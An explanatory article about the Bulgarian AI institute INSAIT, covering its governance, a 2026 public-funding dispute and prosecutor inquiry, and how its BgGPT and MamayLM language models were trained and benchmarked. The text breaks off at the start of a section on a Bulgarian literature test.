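# INSAIT, the Bulgarian AI institute behind BgGPT and COMPL-AI

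## How INSAIT was founded, who runs it and who pays for it

The Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology (INSAIT) is a research institute in Sofia, Bulgaria. It opened in April 2022 as a special unit of Sofia University, in partnership with two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL. Its founder and scientific director is Martin Vechev, a professor at ETH Zurich. Bulgarians mostly know the institute for BgGPT, a family of Bulgarian language models. People who work on AI regulation are more likely to know COMPL-AI, a framework that turns the European Union's AI Act into tests for language models. Since late November 2026, INSAIT has also been at the centre of a political row over its public funding, and prosecutors in Sofia have ordered an inquiry.

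A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions and follow instructions. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download to run the model on their own computers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

### Founding and legal form

Bulgaria's parliament, the National Assembly, created INSAIT by a decision, according to Vesti.bg's *Прокуратурата започва проверка на института INSAIT*. The Ministry of Education and Science is its "principal", roughly its parent body within the state. The state committed funding for the ten years from 2021 to 2030, starting the year before the institute opened.

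INSAIT was officially inaugurated on 11 April 2022. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry reported in *The Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence, and Technology (INSAIT)* that the founders spoke of nearly 100 million US dollars over ten years. Professors from ETH Zurich and EPFL had advised on the plans and were to continue lending their scientific expertise. As announced, the Swiss contribution was advice and reputation, while the money was to come from the Bulgarian government and companies.

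INSAIT has an unusual amount of freedom within Sofia University. It describes itself as a special unit with its own regulations and governing boards. Vechev leads the science, and Borislav Petrov is the executive director. A supervisory board oversees them both. Николов (2026) reported in *INSAIT не е виновен за нищо, но държавата ще го надзирава по-добре*, on the business site Money.bg, that Vechev has described the board's members as world-famous professors and technology entrepreneurs from the United States, Switzerland and Israel. Until December 2026, neither the Bulgarian state nor Sofia University had a representative on the board.

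Scientists from MIT, Berkeley, Yale, Princeton, the Technion in Israel and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria supervised and advised the institute from the start. They can judge research in a way that a ministry official can't, and a board of outsiders can also protect hiring from local politics. But the main funder had no seat, and when people began to ask about the money, nobody on the board was accountable to Bulgarian taxpayers.

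A private foundation, also called Insait, exists alongside the institute. Vesti.bg reported a claim that 80% of the people on the institute's management board also sit on the foundation's. Universities often keep a separate charity to receive gifts, but the arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to tell which money belongs to the public institute and which to the private foundation.

### Donors

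INSAIT lists Google, Amazon Web Services, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), VMware and the Bulgarian-founded web-hosting company SiteGround among its donors, along with technology entrepreneurs. According to BCCI, SiteGround and a group of Bulgarian entrepreneurs promised more than 7 million dollars for the launch. That was a small share of the planned 100 million, and the state was always going to be the main funder. In December 2026 the education minister, Georgi Valchev, named Google, Toyota, Amazon Web Services and the phone maker Vivo as international partners. He did not specify whether each partnership involved a donation, a research contract or computing time.

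### Research and rankings

At its launch, INSAIT listed its fields as machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, information security, programming languages, formal methods (mathematical proof that software does what it should), quantum computing and computer architecture. Its stated mission also includes attracting foreign scientists, slowing the brain drain, producing valuable intellectual property and enabling new technology companies. The last two aims matter for the dispute below, because the critics' sharpest question is who owns the companies.

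Eight of the institute's 39 doctoral students are Bulgarian citizens, according to figures that circulated in the dispute and that Vesti.bg repeated. Critics see this as a failure to serve Bulgaria, but it could equally mean the institute is succeeding in its mission to bring foreign talent to Sofia. The number of graduates who stay would be a more useful measure.

Atanasov (2025), in *INSAIT ranks among the leading research institutes in Europe*, reported for Bulgarian National Radio that in December 2025 INSAIT was 13th in Europe on CSRankings, a ranking of computer science institutions. It placed ahead of Oxford, University College London and the Technical University of Berlin. In computer vision it was among the top six in Europe, and the education ministry said it was first in Eastern Europe.

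This is a striking result for an institute less than four years old, but the ranking has limits. CSRankings counts papers by an institution's faculty at selective computer science conferences and divides the credit for each paper among its authors. Users choose which fields and years to include, and the order changes with their choice. Atanasov did not specify either, so "13th in Europe" could refer to all of computer science or only to AI, and to one year or ten. The ranking also measures only papers, not the quality of BgGPT or the institute's benefit to Bulgarian companies.

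### OpenAI and the watermark

On 7 October 2026 Bulgarian media reported that OpenAI had picked "the founder of INSAIT" to help improve its technology for detecting AI-written text. Investor.bg's *OpenAI избра основателя на INSAIT за усъвършенстване на технологията си* explained that the technology puts an invisible watermark into the text. In the usual design, a language model chooses each next word from several likely ones, and a secret key makes some of them slightly more likely to be chosen. Someone who has the key can count how often the text uses the favoured words, and over a few hundred words a high count is very unlikely to arise by chance.

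OpenAI's partner could be INSAIT, ETH Zurich, where Vechev also works, or Vechev personally, so it is still unclear whether the collaboration counts as a success for INSAIT. The headline identifies Vechev by his role as founder but does not name the institute. Until OpenAI or one of the two institutions names the contracting party, it is safe to say only that OpenAI chose Vechev.

### The dispute of November and December 2026

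Representatives of several industry associations had made similar complaints almost two years earlier, when they met Tomislav Donchev, then minister of innovation, and warned that a lack of reporting could compromise a good idea. In a series of social media posts in November 2026, Nikolay Raychev, a professor of computer science, questioned the technical effectiveness and real value of the institute's work.

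The row reached the national news through Dobroslav Dimitrov, a technology entrepreneur who co-founded the satellite company EnduroSat and speaks for BRAIT, an association of high-technology employers. On 27 November the site News.bg published an interview with Dimitrov by Константинов (2026), in *ДАНС трябва да влезе в INSAIT, 168 млн. потънаха безотчетно*. The headline calls for the State Agency for National Security to go into INSAIT. Dimitrov alleged that:

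- the state had already invested about 168 million leva, out of a planned 300 million, and industry had seen too few concrete results for it;
- INSAIT, Sofia University and several ministers refused to hand over financial and other reports;
- Vechev and close associates had set up the private foundation, and donations meant for the public institute went there;
- Vechev and colleagues had started at least two companies, in Zurich and London, on the basis of work that the state had paid for, while Bulgaria held no share in them and received nothing for the rights;
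- the institute was a potential danger to national security, because it paid scholarships to many researchers from China and some of its doctoral students were under suspicion of ties to Chinese intelligence.

Dimitrov argued that technology made with public money needs clear rules and some way for the public to get a return, but did not object to start-ups as such. The industry associations wanted a representative of the state or of business in the institute's management, and an independent audit of its finances and technology. The claim about Chinese intelligence is the most serious on the list and the hardest for an outsider to check. It matters more because INSAIT works with the Ministry of Defence, the tax agency and the national audit office.

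Dimitrov repeated his points about transparency, firms abroad and security in a second interview the next day, Mediapool's *Скъпият мит INSAIT* (2026). Vechev, INSAIT's founder, responded on social media that the attacks were the work of "cheap manipulators of public opinion, pseudo-experts" and tricksters. On Monday 30 November he responded more formally, saying in Mediapool's *NSAIT* (2026) that INSAIT is a public institute and that every euro it spends is subject to financial control.

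The same day, the Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opened a file on its own initiative. It gave the national police two months to inquire and report, which puts the deadline at the end of January 2027. The prosecutors explained the inquiry's scope on 3 December, in a statement carried by News.bg's *СГП проверява има ли нередности с финансирането, разработки на INSAIT* (2026). The police are to find out how the education ministry gave money to INSAIT, which projects it paid for and how it checked the spending, so the inquiry concerns the ministry's conduct as well as the institute's. It comes before any decision on whether there are signs of a crime. The prosecutors stressed that ordering it does not establish wrongdoing, and that any conclusion for or against a crime would be premature.

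The government and INSAIT reached an agreement between those two statements. On 2 December, Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Pulev, the innovation minister Ivan Vasilev and Valchev appeared before the press with Vechev. The state would get a representative on the supervisory board, and INSAIT would publish its financial reports. According to Mediapool's *Държавата вкарва свой представител в INSAIT* (2026), Pulev spoke of a larger role for the state in "various" governing structures of the institute, which sounds like more than one seat. The ministers did not make clear how the state would choose its representative or hold that person to account. They promised that INSAIT would keep its academic autonomy. Pulev said in Focus' *Пулев* (2026) that INSAIT's leaders had promised to cooperate fully with the investigators.

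At the briefing, Vechev also explained why the reports had not been public. He said that Sofia University does not publish breakdowns for its units and faculties, and that INSAIT had prepared scientific and financial reports for the university, the ministry and the Swiss partners, but nobody had ever asked it to publish them. This contradicts Dimitrov, who said that the institute, the university and ministers had refused requests. By both accounts, taxpayers could not look up the figures.

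BRAIT, an association of 32 industry groups, published its own position on 2 December, in much milder terms than the interviews. It says it supports INSAIT, respects academic autonomy and does not want basic science judged only by its immediate economic effect. It asks for clear reporting on results and transparent rules on intellectual property and access to publicly funded infrastructure. News.bg's *БРАИТ не иска да овладява INSAIT, а елементарна отчетност и прозрачност* (2026) reported that the association also rejects the accusation that industry wants to take over the institute. The deal of 2 December meets the request for published accounts but leaves the question of intellectual property unresolved.

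Boyko Borissov, leader of the opposition party GERB, called INSAIT the cherry on the cake of the Bulgarian IT sector and told Prime Minister Rumen Radev to stop his henchmen from harassing it, according to Mediapool's *Борисов* (2026). A day later, at the opening of a cabinet meeting, Radev said GERB activists were attacking INSAIT to wreck the government's plans to modernise the economy. He added that prosecutors, who he said ignore hundreds of publications about corruption, had acted in step with the attacks, as Панайотова (2026) reported in *Румен Радев*. Radev had shown some support for INSAIT in June, when he received its leaders to discuss a wider partnership, according to Focus' *Радев и ръководството на INSAIT обсъдиха разширяване на партньорството* (2026). Each side claims to defend the institute and blames the other for the attacks, but none of this helps establish whether Dimitrov's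 claims are true.

INSAIT published a longer answer on 5 December, in Mediapool's *Колко струва INSAIT и какво получава България* (2026). It said that the state had provided 28.56 million euros over five years, not the 160 million leva that critics quoted. It also said that it reports on its finances every year and had helped bring 45 million euros of European money to Bulgarian business. On 6 December, Fakti.bg's *INSAIT отхвърли критиките за непрозрачност* reported on a television interview with Vechev and Petrov. Petrov spoke of a "multi-layered attack" full of false facts. Both denied that anyone uses INSAIT's work to create companies, a broader denial than one would expect, since the institute's own mission includes the hope of enabling technology companies. Vechev welcomed the idea of a state representative. The inquiry had produced no public results by then.

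### How much money, exactly

Much of the dispute over INSAIT's funding comes from confusing three amounts: what the state planned to give over ten years, what it has paid so far, and what INSAIT has spent. The use of two currencies adds to the confusion. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro at the start of 2026, at a fixed rate of 1.95583 leva to the euro, but people still use both. The government gave the most exact figures, to the cent, at the briefing of 2 December, as Панайотова (2026) reported in *Държавата ще има свой представител в надзорния съвет на INSAIT*.

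| What the figure describes | Who gave it | Million euros | Million leva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, 2021–2030 | Government | 85.1 | 166.5 |
| Planned over ten years | Petrov | 84.9 | 166 |
| "Invested so far" | Dimitrov | 85.9 | 168 |
| Planned in total | Dimitrov | 153.4 | 300 |
| Provided, 2021–2025 | Government and INSAIT | 28.6 | 55.9 |
| Spent in the first five years | Petrov | 7.7 | 15 |
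| Spent | Vechev | 15 | 29.3 |

Dimitrov's figure of 168 million leva is almost certainly wrong. It is within 1% of the government's ten-year commitment, so someone appears to have mistaken planned funding for money already paid. The government says the state has paid 55.9 million leva, a third of Dimitrov's figure. The demand for public accounts does not depend on the larger number, and the institute's own figures support it reasonably well.

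In the same interview, Petrov and Vechev gave 15 million leva and 15 million euros for what seems to be the same spending. The euro figure is nearly double the other, and neither of them explained the difference. Most likely, one of them named the wrong currency by mistake. Vechev also said that INSAIT had attracted more than 65 million euros in investments and donations for Bulgaria, close to four times what it had spent from public funds. That ratio roughly fits spending of 15 million euros, whereas 15 million leva would make it more than eight.

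Even using the euro figure, the state provided about 13.6 million euros more than INSAIT spent. If Petrov's figure in leva were right, the gap would be almost 21 million euros. The money may have been set aside for later years, or the two men may have left out some kinds of cost. It is also unclear why the state has provided only a third of its ten-year commitment in the first half of the period, where Dimitrov's planned 300 million leva come from, and whether the 45 million euros of European money are part of the 65 million. INSAIT has agreed to publish reports going back to its founding, which should answer at least the questions about spending.

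## How the BgGPT models are built

INSAIT builds its BgGPT models by taking open-weight models from other companies and training them further, mostly on Bulgarian text. The first base model came from the French company Mistral, and the later ones are versions of Google's Gemma. In BNT's *Today INSAIT presented the new functionalities of the Bulgarian artificial intelligence*, Vechev named Gemma as one of the open models BgGPT is built on.

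Starting from an existing model saves the cost of the original training. It also reduces the need for Bulgarian text, which is scarce. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024) started with 30 trillion tokens from 84 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A token is the unit a language model reads, usually a word or part of one. After filtering, they had 50 to 80 billion tokens of Bulgarian. An English-centred model has also learned mathematics and programming that are useful in any language.

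Further training on raw text, known as continued pretraining, can make a model lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen because training on Bulgarian text changes the same parameters that store the model's English and arithmetic skills.

Without further training, even strong models sometimes answer a Bulgarian question in English or mix the two languages, and they do worse on the same tasks in Bulgarian than in English. Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 77.2 out of 100 on TriviaQA, a general knowledge benchmark, but 46.8 on the Bulgarian translation. The gap was much smaller in school mathematics, where it scored 85.9 in English and 81.0 in Bulgarian.

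### Releases and licences

On 15 January 2024 INSAIT (2024) announced the first BgGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than 3 billion Bulgarian sentences. In February INSAIT released the model for download as BgGPT-7B-Instruct-v0.1. It builds on Mistral-7B, and its permissive Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

On 19 November 2024, INSAIT (2024) released three models built on Gemma 2, with 2.6, 9 and 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *INSAIT creates leading Bulgarian-first LLM with Gemma 2*, the team had tried other base models and preferred Gemma because it was compact and did better in Bulgarian and English. BgGPT 3.0 followed on 26 March 2026, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *INSAIT has presented BgGPT 3.0* (2026). It builds on Gemma 3 and has versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

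INSAIT chose the licence terms for its first model, but since switching to Gemma it has passed on Google's. The model cards for *BgGPT-Gemma-2-27B-IT-v1.0* and *BgGPT-Gemma-3-27B-IT* both list the Gemma Terms of Use. Companies can still use the models commercially, free of charge, and train them further.

INSAIT's paper on the models built on Gemma 2 has "BgGPT 1.0" in its title, but the institute now calls the same models BgGPT 2.0.

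### The training data

The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model is the best documented of the series. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *BgGPT 1.0*, described its data and gave scores for every stage of training. (This is Veselin Raychev, not the Nikolay Raychev who has criticised the institute.)

For the web text, the team adapted RedPajama-V2, an open pipeline for rating web pages, to the Cyrillic alphabet. They wrote a list of Bulgarian "bad words" and trained classifiers to tell ordinary pages from better sources such as Wikipedia, books and news. The pipeline also sorts pages into three groups by how well a language model can predict their text, and the team dropped the worst group. That left more than 100 million Bulgarian documents. The team looked through examples for each quality measure and chose cut-offs, usually rejecting the top and bottom 5%. Applying these cut-offs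 and removing duplicates reduced the set to 46 million documents.

Web pages make up about 85% of the Bulgarian data. Most of the rest is legal text and books, with smaller amounts of Wikipedia, parliamentary transcripts and machine-translated exercises. The team repeated most of the smaller, better sources two to four times.

They also added about 17 billion tokens of English text and code. This technique, called experience replay, keeps training the model on the kind of material it originally learned from, so it forgets less. Google hasn't published Gemma's training data, so the team had to guess at the mixture. Half of theirs is English web text, about a quarter is English Wikipedia, and the rest is code and examples of instructions with answers.

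This totals around 100 billion tokens, of which INSAIT counts 85 billion as Bulgarian. The figure of around 100 billion tokens "in Bulgarian" in the November 2024 press release is too high.

The choice of English training data strongly affected the results. In the Branch-and-Merge paper, Alexandrov and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same Bulgarian data with two kinds of English replay. With only English web text, ordinary training raised the Bulgarian average from 43.10 to 43.71 and cut the English average from 59.81 to 51.44. With the fuller mixture, the Bulgarian average was 52.16 and the English average was 62.03. Part of that gain may come from practice for the tests, since the fuller mixture includes instruction examples and mathematics exercises.

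### Branch-and-Merge

Branch-and-Merge is INSAIT's method for reducing forgetting. It relies on model merging, which combines the parameters of two trained models into one model without further training. The procedure is short:

1. Split the training data into parts.
2. Make two copies of the current model and train each on a different part.
3. Merge the two copies.
4. Start again from the merged model with the next two parts, until none are left.

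For the Gemma 2 model, the team split the data into eight parts, G1 to G8. The odd-numbered parts are mostly Bulgarian, and the even-numbered ones contain more English.

Alexandrov and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging the copies in terms of "task vectors". A copy's task vector is τ₁ = θ₁ − θ, where θ is the starting model's parameters and θ₁ is the copy's parameters after training. It lists how far training moved each parameter. The researchers treat each task vector as the best available change plus random error. If the errors in two copies are independent, averaging the copies reduces the typical error by a factor of √2, or about 30%. Training in pairs also means four consecutive rounds instead of eight, so the model ends up closer to where it started and forgets less.

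A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, also keeps a model close to its starting point. The team tested this on Meta's Llama-3-8B. Branch-and-Merge and ordinary training at half the learning rate both moved the parameters about 66% as far as ordinary training at the full rate. Branch-and-Merge scored 53.40 in Bulgarian and 66.24 in English, compared with 52.63 and 65.06 for ordinary training at the halved rate and 53.11 and 64.84 at the full rate. Its gain over full-rate training, 0.3 points in Bulgarian and 1.4 in English, is useful but much smaller than the effect of the English mixture on Mistral-7B.

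The merge itself uses spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. With φ as the angle between the two task vectors and c as a mixing ratio between 0 and 1, the formulas are:

φ = arccos( τ₁·τ₂ / (|τ₁| |τ₂|) )

τ′ = [sin((1−c)φ) / sin φ] τ₁ + [sin(cφ) / sin φ] τ₂

θ′ = θ + τ′

A plain average takes the midpoint of the straight line between two vectors, while SLERP follows the arc between them. If the two task vectors are equally long and at right angles, their plain average is only 71% as long as either one, but SLERP with c = ½ gives a vector of full length that points halfway between them. If they point in nearly the same direction, the two methods give nearly the same result. In a test on a smaller set of Bulgarian data, the average score in Bulgarian was 51.88 with SLERP and 51.98 with plain averaging, so the choice doesn't seem to matter much.

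### What each stage did to the scores

The table shows the 27-billion-parameter model's scores at successive stages of training. The English figure is an average over eight benchmarks. The Bulgarian figure covers translations of the same eight plus two sets of Bulgarian school exams. ⊕ means a merge, and IT is Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2.

| Stage | English | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|
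| Gemma 2 27B, the base model | 74.47 | 60.95 |
| G1 | 74.15 | 62.43 |
| G2 | 73.36 | 60.57 |
| G1⊕G2 | 74.76 | 62.53 |
| G3 | 73.99 | 62.43 |
| G4 | 73.25 | 62.01 |
| IT | 75.08 | 60.51 |
| G4⊕IT | 75.99 | 63.97 |
| G3⊕(G4⊕IT) | 75.89 | 64.59 |
| G5 | 73.84 | 63.03 |
| G6 | 73.39 | 62.88 |
| G5⊕G6 | 74.11 | 63.42 |
| G7 | 73.75 | 63.40 |
| G8 | 73.52 | 63.05 |
| G8⊕IT | 75.87 | 64.35 |
| G7⊕(G8⊕IT) | 75.57 | 65.06 |
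| After instruction fine-tuning | 75.12 | 64.62 |

Training on G2 alone lowered the English average from 74.47 to 73.36, even though G2 has more English than G1. The English TriviaQA score fell from 78.0 to 74.2, while the school mathematics score rose from 73.9 to 80.2, probably because the English mixture includes mathematics exercises. Alexandrov and colleagues write that both parts improved Bulgarian performance overall, but their table shows the G2 model scoring slightly below the base model.

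Merging G1 with G2 brought the English score up to 74.76, above the starting point, and the Bulgarian score to 62.53. G1 already had almost all of the Bulgarian gain, so the merge mainly restored English performance.

In the next round the team departed from the plain method. They first merged G4 with IT, hoping to bring in skills from Google's instruction training, whose data isn't public. Then they merged the result with G3. If both mixing ratios are one half, the shares work out as follows:

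G4⊕IT = ½ G4 + ½ IT

G3⊕(G4⊕IT) = ½ G3 + ½ (½ G4 + ½ IT) = ½ G3 + ¼ G4 + ¼ IT

A quarter of the merged model therefore comes from Google's instruction-tuned model. This calculation is exact for plain averages and approximate for SLERP. The team did the same with G7 and G8 at the end. By the same calculation, if every ratio is one half, Google's instruction-tuned model makes up 7/16 of the last merge, or about 44%. A quarter is added directly, and 3/16 comes through G7 and G8, which descend from the earlier merge.

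That is a large share, but Google's work doesn't account for all of the improvement. The merge of G4 and IT scored 63.97 in Bulgarian, higher than G4 (62.01) or IT (60.51) alone.

The second half of the data added little to the Bulgarian score. After G3 and G4, the merged model scored 64.59 in Bulgarian. Four more parts of the data and three more merges raised that to 65.06, while the English score fell by about 0.3 points.

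Gains of a few tenths also call for some caution, because the merged models have a small built-in advantage over the unmerged ones. For each merge, the team tried ratios between 0.3 and 0.7 and kept the one with the best averages on the benchmarks in the table, giving priority to Bulgarian.

### Instruction fine-tuning

After continued pretraining, a model can continue a text but isn't yet a good assistant. Instruction fine-tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good answers. For the Gemma 2 model, INSAIT used roughly 274,000 examples and trained on each one twice.

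About 100,000 were English conversations and mathematics problems. Another 31,000 were conversations, mathematics and code that the team had translated with Google Translate. They searched the translations for inconsistencies, such as a word left in English in one sentence and translated in the next, and corrected those by hand.

The largest group, about 140,000 questions, came from people who used INSAIT's public chat and consented to the collection. The team removed sensitive information. To see what people asked about, they sorted 2,000 questions by hand, drew up 82 topics and had a language model label the rest. Most questions concerned science and education or asked the model to write something, and a fair number were about Bulgaria.

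The refusal data also came from the chats. An earlier BgGPT model translated the logs into English, and a Mistral model picked out unsafe or inappropriate questions. Human annotators then removed poor examples and wrote a refusal for each remaining question. Alexandrov and colleagues report 550 of these pairs in their text and 500 in their table. By either count, refusals make up about 0.2% of the training examples.

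INSAIT also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the one people prefer. More than 70 people wrote a total of 1,500 prompts. Several models answered them, and annotators chose the best answer or edited the closest one. The work was slow, and the improvement from so little data was insignificant, so the team dropped the method. They kept the preferred answers as ordinary training examples, which improved the model's style.

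A further 1,000 examples covered rhymes, songs and poems. Earlier BgGPT models, trained mostly on translated instructions, often paired Bulgarian words as rhymes because their English equivalents rhyme. The team used a rhyming dictionary to write exercises, but found that too many caused overfitting.

Fine-tuning slightly lowered both averages. The team also built a more complicated version by merging separately tuned English and Bulgarian models, then merging the result with the chat model. It scored 75.93 in English and 65.49 in Bulgarian, better than the model they released. They preferred the simpler model for its safety, style and helpfulness, and it also did better when they used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge.

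### What changed with Gemma 3

For BgGPT 3.0, the team rebuilt the web data and extended it from October 2023 to May 2025. *Announcing BgGPT 3.0* describes a stricter selection than before. Removing near-duplicates reduced 113 million unique documents to 35 million, and quality filtering reduced those to about 23 million, or less than 40 billion tokens. INSAIT had aimed for 100 billion tokens in earlier versions but saw the benchmark gains level off, much as in the table above. This time it repeated the better documents instead of keeping weaker ones.

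In its general announcement, INSAIT describes a dataset of more than 100 billion Bulgarian words. This is hard to reconcile with 40 billion tokens, since a word is usually at least one token. The larger figure may include repeated documents or data from earlier versions.

Gemma 3 can read much longer texts, up to about 131,000 tokens at once. To preserve this ability, INSAIT sorted the documents into 320 groups by similarity, filled each long training sequence with documents from a single group, and avoided splitting documents. The instruction data now draws on millions of questions from consenting chat users, along with translated and synthetic examples, some of which include the standing instructions that a company might give its assistant.

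Merging became even more important with Gemma 3. INSAIT reports that its separately tuned models were only slightly better than the original Gemma 3, and that merging them with SLERP produced the clear improvement. It hasn't published stage-by-stage scores like those for the Gemma 2 model, so outsiders can't work out how much each merge contributed or how much of Google's instruction-tuned model is in the result.

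BgGPT 3.0 can also interpret images, although INSAIT did not train it on them. Instead, INSAIT attached Gemma 3's original image component to the adapted language model. Scores on image benchmarks still went up, which surprised the team.

### MamayLM, the Ukrainian version

INSAIT has used the same approach for MamayLM, a series of Ukrainian models. The first had 9 billion parameters and was based on Gemma 2. In 2025 the institute released version 1.0, based on Gemma 3, in two sizes of 4 and 12 billion parameters, and coordinated the release with Ukraine's digital ministry, according to INSAIT.

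INSAIT's *MamayLM v1.0* describes training on 81 billion tokens of Ukrainian and English. The team split the data into only two parts and combined the resulting models, then tuned separate English and Ukrainian versions and merged those. Image scores rose here too, again without any image training. The team reasons that the image component only converts a picture into a form the language model can read, so a model that knows the language better answers questions about pictures better.

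In 2026 INSAIT released MamayLM 2.0, also built on Gemma 3, in versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Alexandrov and colleagues had already tested Branch-and-Merge on German, so the method has now worked for Bulgarian, Ukrainian and German. All three languages have a fair amount of text online, and the base models already had some ability in each. The team warns that success isn't guaranteed for languages with much less text.

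## How well BgGPT performs and who uses it

In INSAIT's own tests, BgGPT handles Bulgarian better than other open-weight models of its size. In an independent test of free chat services in July 2026, it scored well below Gemini and ChatGPT. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks and compared BgGPT with different models.

### INSAIT's benchmarks in late 2024

When INSAIT released its Gemma 2 models in November 2024, it published results on ten Bulgarian benchmarks, each scored out of 100. The table gives the averages and the results for five of the benchmarks.

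| Model | Average | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) | TriviaQA | Ministry exams | EXAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT 27B | 64.67 | 69.8 | 77.3 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 60.51 | 69.8 | 81.0 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.49 | 75.3 | 68.5 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.25 | 78.8 | 81.7 | 31.8 | 46.0 | 51.8 |
| BgGPT 9B | 61.27 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 43.6 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
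| Gemma-2-9b-it | 55.36 | 63.1 | 75.7 | 31.3 | 47.3 | 49.6 |

(The ten separate scores for BgGPT 27B average 64.62, so the published 64.67 looks like a small slip.)

The 9-billion-parameter model is arguably the more impressive of the two. It scored almost six points higher than the Gemma model of the same size and slightly higher than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

Eight of the ten benchmarks are translations from English. Alexandrov and colleagues ran them through Google Translate, searched for likely errors and had professional translators correct those. In Winogrande, where a model has to choose which of two things a sentence refers to, they rephrased questions where the grammatical gender of Bulgarian words could give away the answer. They dropped a Bulgarian version of another benchmark, XNLI, because the wording was confusing and every model scored around 50%.

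Translated tests show whether a model can reason and recall facts in Bulgarian, but they measure little of its knowledge of Bulgaria. Only EXAMS, a set of high-school questions, and the education ministry's exams were originally in Bulgarian. On those two, BgGPT 27B beat Gemma by 2.5 and 3.0 points, less than its average lead of about four. Its largest gain was on ARC-Easy, a set of translated science questions, where the score rose from 63.4 to 78.1. It did not improve on MMLU, and it lost almost four points in school mathematics.

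BgGPT also had a small advantage over its rivals, since INSAIT had used the same benchmarks to choose how to merge its models.

### School exams and chat, with GPT-4o as the judge

Most of the ten benchmarks need the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer. Paid services usually hide these probabilities, so INSAIT used two other tests to compare BgGPT with those services.

The first used 10,088 multiple-choice questions from the ministry's exams for grades 4 to 12. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote them as open questions and removed those that no longer made sense, leaving 8,828. GPT-4o then graded each model's answers against the answer key on the Bulgarian school scale, from 2 (the lowest) to 6.

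| Model | Average | Literature | History | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.58 | 5.22 | 5.64 | 5.68 |
| BgGPT 27B | 5.41 | 4.93 | 5.42 | 5.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.38 | 4.78 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5.36 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 5.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.29 | 4.46 | 5.19 | 5.69 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 5.28 | 4.55 | 5.12 | 5.47 |

BgGPT's clearest gain over Gemma was in literature, the weakest subject for every model. BgGPT matched a Llama model fifteen times its size, but its overall lead over GPT-4o-mini was only 0.03 of a mark.

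GPT-4o rewrote and filtered the questions, marked the answers, and was also one of the models tested. The answer key limits how far it could favour any model, but the rewriting also caused problems. In one example, the original question offered four lists of philosophers, and the correct one was Descartes, Leibniz and Spinoza. The open version asked which philosophers are known for the idea of innate ideas. A model named Plato, Descartes and Leibniz. GPT-4o treated Plato as a mistake, though he is a defensible answer to the rewritten question, and still judged the reply mostly correct.

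The marks also look generous compared with the multiple-choice results. BgGPT scored 54.2% on the ministry's questions in multiple-choice form, while a mark of 5.41 is about 85% of the way from the lowest mark on the scale to the highest. Discarding questions and letting the models explain their reasoning probably account for some of the difference.

For the second test, which had no answer key, INSAIT took 3,000 real questions from consenting users of its chat, kept separate from those in the training data. It used GPT-4o to compare BgGPT's answer to each question with a rival model's and either pick the better one or call a tie. Each pair was judged in both orders, because a judge model may favour whichever answer comes first. By this measure, BgGPT was clearly better than GPT-4o-mini and level with GPT-4o or slightly ahead. INSAIT reported similar results against Anthropic's Claude Haiku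 and Claude Sonnet, and announced that its model was "on par with the best commercial models".

This result depends heavily on GPT-4o's judgment. A judge model can reward a confident style or a long answer even when the facts are wrong. Alexandrov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may not write perfect Bulgarian itself, and that it may overlook incorrect Bulgarian or a mixture of languages in other models' answers. Another problem is that INSAIT had trained the version of BgGPT that GPT-4o rated highest, which it had already released, on questions from the same chat service. A blind comparison by Bulgarian readers would have been a much better test.

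### Safety

The paper's abstract mentions benchmarks for safety as well as chat, but the paper reports no safety scores. Alexandrov and colleagues do warn that such models may be unreliable and that anyone building on them should test them thoroughly for the intended use.

The Bulgarian blog preslav.me (2024) praised INSAIT's achievement but raised a different worry, that propagandists could also use a model that writes good Bulgarian. Bulgaria has long had problems with disinformation and a partisan yellow press. Refusal training gives limited protection, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and remove the refusals.

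### BgGPT 3.0

For the models released in March 2026, INSAIT added tests of instruction following, harder reasoning, long documents and images. It compared the models with two open-weight families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, but this time not with paid services.

BgGPT 3.0 with 27 billion parameters beat all the Gemma and Qwen models in both Bulgarian and English on the combined score for four tests in which the model writes out its answer. It scored 14% higher than the previous 27-billion BgGPT on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It also beat a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters on long documents in Bulgarian. It made gains on image tests too, including EXAMS-V, where the exam question is part of the picture.

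One comparison in the announcement is less favorable to the idea of a national model. Google's ordinary Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, roughly matched the combined Bulgarian score of the older BgGPT, with 27 billion. BgGPT still led by 15% on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, but Gemma 3 was 9% better at following instructions. Google's general model had therefore caught up overall after one new generation, and INSAIT had to rebuild BgGPT on Gemma 3 to get ahead again.

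### Marinov's literature test

Vladislav Marinov of the University of Veliko Tarnovo expected a model adapted to Bulgarian to do better on Bulgarian literature than general models. Marinov tested this in *Large Language Models and Bulgarian Literature*, using the national exam that pupils take at the end of 7th grade.

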